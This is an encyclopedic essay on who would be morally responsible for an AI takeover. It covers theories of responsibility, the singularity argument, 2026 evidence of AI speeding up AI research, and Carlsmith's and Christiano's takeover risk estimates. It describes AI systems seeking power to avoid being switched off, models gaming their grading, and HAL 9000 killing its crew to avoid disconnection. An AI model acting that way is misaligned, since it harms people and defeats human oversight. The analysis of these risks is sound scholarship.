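# Agency and Moral Responsibility in an AI Takeover

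## What a takeover is, and what it takes to be responsible for one

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world's affairs, so that humans can no longer direct or reverse what happens. Much of the writing about takeovers concerns how likely one is and how to prevent it. Philosophical work on agency and responsibility bears on whether a takeover would be anybody's fault.

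An earthquake, a military coup and a machine that seizes a power grid could each leave a country without electricity for a month and kill the same number of people. Nobody blames the earthquake, but people blame the officers behind the coup, and courts can try them. It is harder to say who or what is to blame when a machine seizes the grid. The machine may have planned the seizure, as the officers planned the coup, or it may have had no understanding of what it was doing, and in either case somebody built it and switched it on.

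Whether a takeover could happen, whether it would be bad, and whether someone would be to blame for it are separate questions. An earthquake is bad even though no one is to blame for it. Someone who plots a takeover and fails has still done something blameworthy.

### Gaining power and losing it

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, which discussions of takeover tend to conflate. Bales thinks the step from the first to the second needs an argument, even though it seems obvious, because "power" has more than one meaning. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do, while power *to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. A tyrant who holds illegitimate power over a population thereby deprives it of power, but someone can gain power *to* without anyone else losing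 it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and able to do far more than before, and the patients can do more too.

The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns "power to", the ability to achieve goals. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to acquire them. Inferring human defeat directly from this shifts the meaning of "power" to power over people. Bales adds premises to connect the two. A system might take control of people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off, or it might take resources that people need. The first route requires a system strong enough to control people but not so superior that it has little to gain from their work or fear from their resistance. It also works best if force serves the system better than trade. The worst outcomes mostly depend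 on long-term, large-scale goals. Bales considers the existing arguments for these premises speculative and leans towards scepticism about takeover, but calls the matter unsettled.

Human disempowerment is humanity's loss of the power to shape its own future, whether or not any agent set out to take it. Bales distinguishes three forms:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who sets the training with the team's consent, and for its good, has power over the players without dominating them.
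- **Incapacitation** is the loss of the means to build a decent daily life, such as food, shelter and social ties.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes.

In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, but they have no say in the civilisation that AI systems build using the rest of the galaxy.

The form of takeover affects who can be blamed. Domination requires a dominator, so at least one candidate for blame exists. Incapacitation could result from many systems each taking a little control, much as a swarm of locusts strips a field that no single locust has stripped. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, but notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

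Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that existing definitions differ too much to yield a common one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risks that arise when people can no longer reliably steer, change or turn off a model. The International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Either could happen without a takeover, because a model that nobody can shut down may still have little power.

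The same report divides such scenarios into passive and active ones, as does *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). In passive scenarios, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or under competitive pressure. In active scenarios, the systems behave in ways that bypass or oppose human oversight. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that AI could disrupt human affairs enough to destroy that ability without gaining any control itself. If this happened gradually, humans would be disempowered without anyone having seized power.

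### Cause, blame and law

"Responsible" has several senses. Being causally responsible for an outcome means having brought it about, which storms and tools can do as well as people. Being morally responsible means being a fit target of praise or blame. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Talbert warns against inferring the second from the first. Young children cause things for which it would be inappropriate to hold them morally responsible. An adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch has caused it, but may well deserve no blame if they had no reason to expect it.

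Legal responsibility means being answerable in law, through punishment, damages or other orders. Serious crimes generally require *mens rea*, a mental element such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, and people look for something similar when they blame each other in private life. Under strict liability, however, a court can make a firm pay for a leak without asking what anyone there knew or intended. A legal judgment against somebody therefore does not prove moral fault, and people may also act wrongly without facing any legal consequence.

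Another distinction is between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent has moral duties, and its acts can be right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes agents as having responsibilities, and patients as having rights because harm to them matters. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is a patient and not yet an agent. Proof that an AI system could suffer would therefore not show that it could be guilty of anything, and a system that nobody could hurt might conceivably still be guilty of something.

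Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separated moral agency from responsibility in 2004. They proposed a "mind-less morality" in which an artificial agent can be accountable for what it does, and open to censure, without being responsible for it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that this has little value, and compares it to saying that someone who swats a fly is holding the fly responsible. The objection has some force if the question is blame, because people can switch off or retrain a dangerous machine for the same reason they repair a dangerous bridge, without blaming either.

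### The conditions of moral responsibility

According to Sripada (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists agree that control and knowledge are the two core conditions of moral responsibility. More fully, responsibility for an outcome requires an agent who causally contributed to it, had control and knowledge, and had some ability to respond to moral reasons. In ordinary life, the lack of any of these can be an excuse.

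**Agency.** A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp and starts a fire causes harm but does not act in the full sense, because the sleepwalker lacks intentional agency, the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) contrasts a sleepwalker with a person who commits a premeditated crime.

Agency in a wider sense comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities that make up agency: representing the world, having goals, estimating the value of possible acts, choosing between them, planning, learning from the results, and doing all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor has a few of these capacities, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A grain of sand that drifts along the same path as the larva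 has none. But nobody would blame the larva for what it does, so agency this limited cannot be enough for blame.

**Causal contribution.** An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it helped cause it. If a man plans to poison his neighbour, but the neighbour dies of a stroke before the man has opened the bottle, he is to blame for the plan but not for the death. With machines, the difficulty will often be that there are too many contributors, since a system's output may depend on its designers, its training data, its operator and the other systems around it.

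**Control.** Someone who falls on a stranger because a third person pushed him has an excuse, and someone who acts under threat often does too. Philosophers disagree about how much control responsibility requires. List thinks AI systems could have free will, and he counts the possibility of acting otherwise among its requirements. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require this possibility. In his example, Jones is considering an act that Black wants him to do, and Black will interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones seems as responsible as anyone, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Critics ask how Black could be sure in advance what Jones would do. If prior causes fixed Jones's choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If they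 didn't fix it, he may have had an alternative.

It can also be hard to find out how much control a person had. Addiction used to be the standard example of an irresistible desire, but Sripada cites evidence that people with addictions avoid drugs when a police officer is beside them and turn drugs down for modest rewards. They also repeatedly try to quit and fail, with considerable harm to themselves, which would be surprising if they had full control. Sripada leaves open how much control they have.

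**Knowledge.** Sripada compares two doctors who each give a patient the wrong type of blood. The first didn't check the chart because she was in a hurry to play golf. The second checked, but the chart was wrong because of a rare laboratory error. Neither knew the blood was the wrong type, but only the second has an excuse, because the first was to blame for her ignorance. Likewise, not knowing what an AI system would do excuses the people who built and released it only if they made the checks they ought to have made.

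Philosophers disagree more about whether moral ignorance excuses people than about whether factual ignorance does. Michael Slote argued that ancient Greek slave owners were unable to see that slavery was wrong, because it was everywhere and they could conceive of no alternative. Michele Moody-Adams replied that such people chose not to look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a much stricter view of both kinds of ignorance, held by Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and others. On this view, an act done in ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong at the time. Such earlier acts may be rare or very hard to identify, so most everyday blame would need revision, and many opponents take that as a reason to look for a weaker condition. An AI system might have factual knowledge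 without moral knowledge, predicting exactly what its acts would do to people but not grasping that this counted against those acts.

**Responding to moral reasons.** Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act differently because of them. A three-year-old who hits her brother may know that it hurts him and may have meant to do it, but adults don't blame her as they would blame another adult, because she cannot yet weigh his pain as a reason to stop. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* centres on this kind of ability, and Talbert considers their account the most influential of its type.

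Fischer and Ravizza accept Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. They think it requires "guidance control", which means that the agent steers the act, even if they couldn't have done otherwise. To test for this, they look at the mechanism that produced the act, meaning the process of thought behind it, rather than at the whole situation. Black's presence ensures that Jones will act as he does whatever reasons he has, but Jones's own deliberation, left alone, would have responded to good reasons. Under hypnosis or brainwashing, the process itself doesn't respond to reasons, so the agent lacks guidance control. The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which they think depends partly on its history.

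*Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of the book, starts from a weak standard, which requires only that the mechanism would respond to some sufficient reason to act otherwise. A woman who would refuse to pay a thousand dollars for a basketball ticket but would happily pay two thousand meets this standard, even though her responses make no sense. A strong standard, which requires the mechanism to respond to every sufficient reason, would excuse nearly all wrongdoers, since they ignore good reasons. The chapter therefore settles on a moderate standard. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral, but the agent need only be capable of acting on them in some circumstances. Critics have attacked the gap between the demanding test for recognising reasons and the lax one for acting on them. Patrick Todd and Neal Tognazzini add that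 someone could pass both tests and still be unable to recognise the particular reason he acted against, in which case blame looks unfair.

### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how people react to the way others treat them, whereas the accounts above start from what the agent is like. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, Strawson writes, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I would feel real resentment only at the contempt. Philosophers now call resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They respond to the good or ill will that people show each other, and on Strawson's view, holding someone responsible is largely a matter of being open to such attitudes towards them.

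Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea against resentment. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are excuses. Others may still demand regard from the man, but he showed no lack of it in this case. "He's only a child" is an exemption. It makes resentment inappropriate, at least for now, and others take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, managing, treating or training someone instead of arguing with them. A machine that did terrible harm could in principle have either plea. If it were excused, it could still be blamed for other acts, but if it were exempt, it would be no more open to blame than a small child or an earthquake.

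On one common reading of Strawson, people are responsible only because others hold them responsible. A society that habitually resented its machines would then make them responsible, which seems to make responsibility too easy to acquire. R. Jay Wallace answers that the practice of blaming includes a standard of fairness, so people can ask whether a given target deserves blame. The answer depends on the target's capacities, and so on conditions much like those above.

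An older view, which Moritz Schlick held in 1930, sets aside what anyone deserves. On this view, asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward so that behaviour improves. Many AI systems would easily count as responsible, since their makers train them by something like reward. But as *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* observes, designers can remove a system's response to incentives as easily as they can build it in, and most people don't think of guilt as something a change of settings can remove.

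Some philosophers also require phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, but others cited in *Artificial Persons* (2026) think an AI system could act and respond to moral reasons without it.

Whatever the verdict on the machine, it need not clear the people around it. When a car crashes, the maker may answer for a design fault, the mechanic for a missed repair and the driver for speeding, all at once. For any takeover, or any smaller harm that an AI system brings about, the questions are these:

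1. Is there an agent, and if so, which system or group is it?
2. Did it cause the outcome?
3. Did it know what it was doing, including what its acts would do to people?
4. Did it control what it did, and could it recognise moral reasons and act differently because of them?
5. Would it have to be conscious to deserve blame?
6. Which humans answer for what happened, and for which part of it?

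## The singularity argument, and whether philosophers should take takeover seriously

The question of who would be to blame for a takeover matters more if one could really happen. The best-known reason to think it could is that machines might come to far exceed human intelligence by designing better machines, an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

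Writers now often call this event the singularity, a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, regretted that academics had mostly left the idea to internet forums and popular books. He restated Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

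### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
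4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems.

In an account published by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, a critic of one of Chalmers's talks complained that he refused to define the three terms. Chalmers does define them in his 2010 paper, where he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This lets him set aside John Searle's doubts about whether a machine could have a mind, since a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world either way.

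Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine whose workings people will eventually be able to copy. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should achieve it much faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

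The second premise depends on whether people build the first human-level system by a method they can extend to build a more intelligent one. Machine learning can be extended, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the process to get a genius, and copying a brain more exactly will not produce a cleverer one. Chalmers expects human-level AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

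The third premise is Good's argument. Suppose AI₁ is the first system beyond human level. If it can build a system that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeds its human creators, and each later system can do the same, the gains add up to superintelligence. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence meant a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it would take 49 generations.

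The singularity argument rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers how it might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started. More intelligent systems might also not be better designers.

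Chalmers replies that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this compares two people at one moment in history, and the argument requires a pattern that holds over dozens of generations of machines. Whether the argument works also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so the measure has to fit ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom.

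Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single thing, and Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version needs only some ability, such as programming, that people can build into a machine to a higher degree than they have it themselves, and that grows at least proportionally each time a machine builds the next. Other abilities will grow too if they depend on it. This leaves open which abilities an explosion would include. Machines might become enormously better at programming without becoming much better at waging war or making peace, and a takeover presumably requires more than programming.

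The defeaters come in two kinds. Situational ones include wars, accidents and energy shortages. Motivational ones arise when those who could take the next step don't want to, or when somebody stops them. Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he doesn't think it's obvious that there will be any.

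### The replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on the paper, and Chalmers responded to 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Their tone varied. The philosopher Jesse Prinz titled his *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, while the economist Robin Hanson found little that was new. Hanson agreed that minds far more capable than ours will probably exist within centuries, but thought this followed from extending historical trends. He also thought the conflicts Chalmers foresaw were the usual ones between generations. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. If a whole society of minds sped up together, its members might see nothing unusual, and outsiders might be unable to follow events.

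Daniel Dennett's contribution, *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, was largely about Chalmers's views on consciousness. Dennett addressed the singularity more directly in a 2015 essay, where he expressed his doubts by comparing it to an urban legend, just plausible enough in principle and with a pleasantly frightening ending. He thought the real danger was that people would give clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. If that is how humans lose control, the explosion argument is irrelevant, and the obvious candidates for blame are the people who gave machines that authority.

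In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most sustained attack on the third premise. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that several things make rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence unlikely. One is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of machines will be harder to improve than the last.

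Bottlenecks are another difficulty. If a tenth of the time on a research project goes into waiting for experiments to run, making all the other work instantaneous speeds the project up only tenfold. Thorstad also points to limits on physical resources, and notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do.

Chalmers had already answered part of this by arguing that, even with diminishing returns, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. The chip example can also support either side. Each doubling became harder, but the doublings continued for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI systems can supply research effort faster than any company can hire. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether this effort grows faster than the difficulty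 of the remaining problems, which is partly an empirical question.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2010 there was little such evidence, because no AI system was doing much AI research. By late 2026 there was some. Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

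Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

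This gives some support to the claim that better AI helps people make better AI, but it tests Thorstad's objections less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chalmers's problem of scale also applies to the index, because "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and nobody knows exactly how points relate to the ability to design a better model.

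Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself, and did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its developers use that power. If computing power grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, efficiency must be improving by more than twice its old rate, perhaps two to three times.
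2. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments has not sped up, the work has to speed up by the square of the gain in efficiency, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

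Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve times. Cotra stresses how uncertain her figure is, and the assumption that work and computing power matter equally is a simplification. She thinks the result is alarming because, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation also gives Thorstad some support, because if researchers work ten times faster and progress only doubles, most of the extra effort is going into bottlenecks and harder problems. An intelligence explosion needs AI's help to keep growing faster than those obstacles do, and we can't tell from one year of data whether it will.

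OpenAI has published another kind of evidence. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with a single bend to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

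We can't tell from the figures what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it did, it benefited all at once from two years of human research and unused computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but acknowledges that OpenAI measured loss on a small set of data.

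Loss also does not measure improvements from later stages of training. It hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although those stages greatly improved OpenAI's models. Kaplan (2026), presenting Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, similarly notes that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

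Neither METR's assessment nor the loss data shows an AI system designing its successor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the published technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the published technique's gain.

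This was a single technique, and newer models may do better. But the result fits METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In Chalmers's argument each system creates the next, but in 2026 people do this with AI assistance, which has become good enough to speed them up a lot.

### From superintelligence to takeover

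Even a complete intelligence explosion need not end in a takeover. Philosophical Disquisitions' *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) distinguishes three theses: that there will be an explosion, that the resulting machines would be unfriendly, and that the whole process is inevitable. An explosion might end disease and poverty or wipe out the human race, and Chalmers declined to say whether it would be good or bad.

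The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to argue for the missing steps. It concerns AI systems that are better than people at some important kinds of work, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier claims are true.

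| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
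| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Setting the numbers out like this shows where people disagree. Someone who doubles only the third estimate, to 80%, doubles the total. The totals of the reviewers Carlsmith invited ranged from far below one percent to more than three quarters. Some critics distrust the method, because multiplying many numbers below one always gives a smaller number, and people who estimate a long chain of steps may forget how much the earlier steps should raise their confidence in the later ones. A trillion dollars of damage, for instance, would be evidence that humans were bad at stopping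 such systems. On the other hand, a chain of plausible steps can make a conclusion feel more likely than it is, since six claims at 90% each come to only 53%.

Thorstad's objections are less damaging to Carlsmith's argument than to Chalmers's, because Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent or arrive in an intelligence explosion. Large numbers of systems somewhat better than people at hacking or persuasion could be enough for the fifth claim. Bales's doubts, set out above, bear on that claim more directly, because gaining resources is different from depriving humans of power. Slower progress would also give people more time to notice and correct early failures.

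Some people who work on AI safety now give much higher figures over much shorter periods. Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method for training AI on people's judgements of its answers, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

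Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His estimate rises to nearly 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Since his 10% takeover estimate is less than half of that, he apparently thinks such a system probably wouldn't overthrow the government, at least in that first year.

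Developers train models by rewarding them for high scores. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's fear that models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. Christiano has worked on this problem for years, so his opinion deserves weight. But his estimates are personal judgments about an event that has never happened, and there is no record of similar forecasts to check them against. They show that an informed person can take a takeover seriously, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

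### Is the subject a distraction?

In his 2016 essay *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, Luciano Floridi argued that people should not spend any attention on the singularity. He objected that believers in it rely on a very weak sense of "could". Their claim that a machine could become ultraintelligent means only that the idea is not contradictory, whereas somebody who already feels unwell could be ill tomorrow in a far stronger sense. He also objected on moral grounds, calling worry about the singularity an irresponsible pastime for people in rich societies who forget the evils that already oppress others.

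*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller's survey of the field, makes a milder version of the second complaint. Müller notes that press coverage often treats AI ethics as if it were only about future technology, even though companies already use data to watch and manipulate people. Opaque systems already help decide who gets credit, bail or a donor organ.

The first complaint was stronger in 2016 than it is now. METR's measurements concern a process already under way at a particular company. They do not establish that there will be an explosion, but the claim that one could happen is no longer just a claim that the idea is consistent. Chalmers gave a different answer in 2010, that even a small chance of so important an event justifies some thought about it. On its own, this reasoning would apply to almost any invented disaster, so there must also be some reason to think that the chance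 is not vanishingly small. Arguments like Carlsmith's are meant to provide one.

Whether one worry draws attention away from another is partly an empirical question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about that, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured what people said soon after reading, not where governments spend money or what philosophers work on. Part of Floridi's complaint still holds, because research time is limited. But some research applies to both immediate harms and takeover. For example, the question of whether anyone is responsible for a decision that no human made arises when an AI system refuses someone a loan as well as in a takeover.

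### What the argument leaves open about blame

The explosion requires little agency. A program that writes better programs, each of which writes better ones still, would satisfy Chalmers's third premise even if none of them wanted anything. When he discusses how people should respond, Chalmers assumes that advanced systems have goals, desires and preferences, and that we can describe them as thinking and making decisions. He admits that this may be anthropomorphism, but considers it a reasonable working assumption.

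Carlsmith describes the systems as agents from the start. They make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. This is close to what the previous section called intentional agency, and it involves a good deal of factual knowledge. If a system seized a power grid because it had worked out that people would then be unable to switch the system off, the seizure could hardly be an accident.

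None of this requires the system to respond to moral reasons. It might consider the deaths it foresaw only to predict how hard people would fight back. The paperclip maximiser case concerns a separate dispute about whether great intelligence tends to bring better goals. The argument doesn't require consciousness either, since Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour. Carlsmith's first five claims are about whether a takeover will happen, and the sixth is about whether it would be bad. Someone could accept all six and still think the system is no more morally responsible for the takeover than an earthquake is for the damage it causes.

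The argument also complicates the question of human responsibility. If each system designs the next, the engineers who built the first do not design the thirtieth and may not be able to understand it. It would be odd to blame them for a particular decision the thirtieth system made. But they may have known that the first would build others, and people can be blamed for starting a process they cannot follow or stop.

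Developers of a dangerous AI system might plead that somebody else would have built it anyway. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government would try to prevent advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This excuse is weaker than it looks. In Frankfurt's example, Jones would have done the act whatever happened, but he still seems responsible because he did it for his own reasons. A company that builds a dangerous system has more freedom than Jones, since it can refuse, even if refusing would not save anyone.

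It is also becoming harder for AI companies to plead ignorance as they measure the process themselves. Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from automated AI research in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing the threshold does not itself cause harm, but if harm came later, it would be relevant to what the company knew, or should have known, when it continued.

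## HAL 9000: could a machine that kills be guilty of murder?

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is the most famous machine to turn on the people around it. HAL's power is limited to one ship, but it does what Carlsmith fears real systems might do. When it learns that people may switch it off, it takes control to stop them.

The ship is on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are hibernating. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail, but Bowman brings the part in and finds nothing wrong with it. A twin computer on Earth indicates that HAL has made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect it if it proves wrong. HAL reads their lips. When Poole next goes outside, HAL uses a pod to kill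 him, and while Bowman is out trying to rescue him, HAL turns off the hibernating crew's life support. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, saying that the plan to disconnect it would endanger the mission. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him to stop.

The film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous. The novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it explains that HAL's general task is to report information accurately, but it has orders to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole. If they were dead, HAL would not have to lie to them.

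### Purposes and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether HAL's killings were murder in an essay first published as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997) and later as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020). It begins with a 1981 clipping from a Philadelphia newspaper about what he calls the first robot homicide. At a Kawasaki factory in Japan, a malfunctioning robot arm pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting down the arm. Machines often kill workers, and Dennett thinks the newspaper reported this death only because people imagine that a robot might have a mind and so be capable of murder.

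Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett points out that the law does not require a killer to feel guilt, or to feel anything. Cold-blooded murderers are not excused for their lack of feeling, and Spock, the unemotional *Star Trek* character, could certainly commit a crime. Whether a killing is murder usually depends on what the killer wanted and believed, and Dennett thinks many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs of a sort.

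This claim rests on an idea that Dennett (1971) explained in *Intentional Systems* using a chess computer. Someone taking what Dennett calls the physical stance would predict the computer's next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. Taking the design stance means reading the program and assuming that the machine will run it properly, but by 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict that way. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance, which means asking what the machine was trying to achieve, what information it had, and which move would be most rational given both. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it in this way, whether or not it really has them.

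Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, is an intentional system in this sense. While Kasparov was attacking its king, it took a stray pawn because it had calculated that it had time to. None of its designers would have dared to play the move. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue won the game, not its designers, just as Kasparov went on to win the match, not his teachers.

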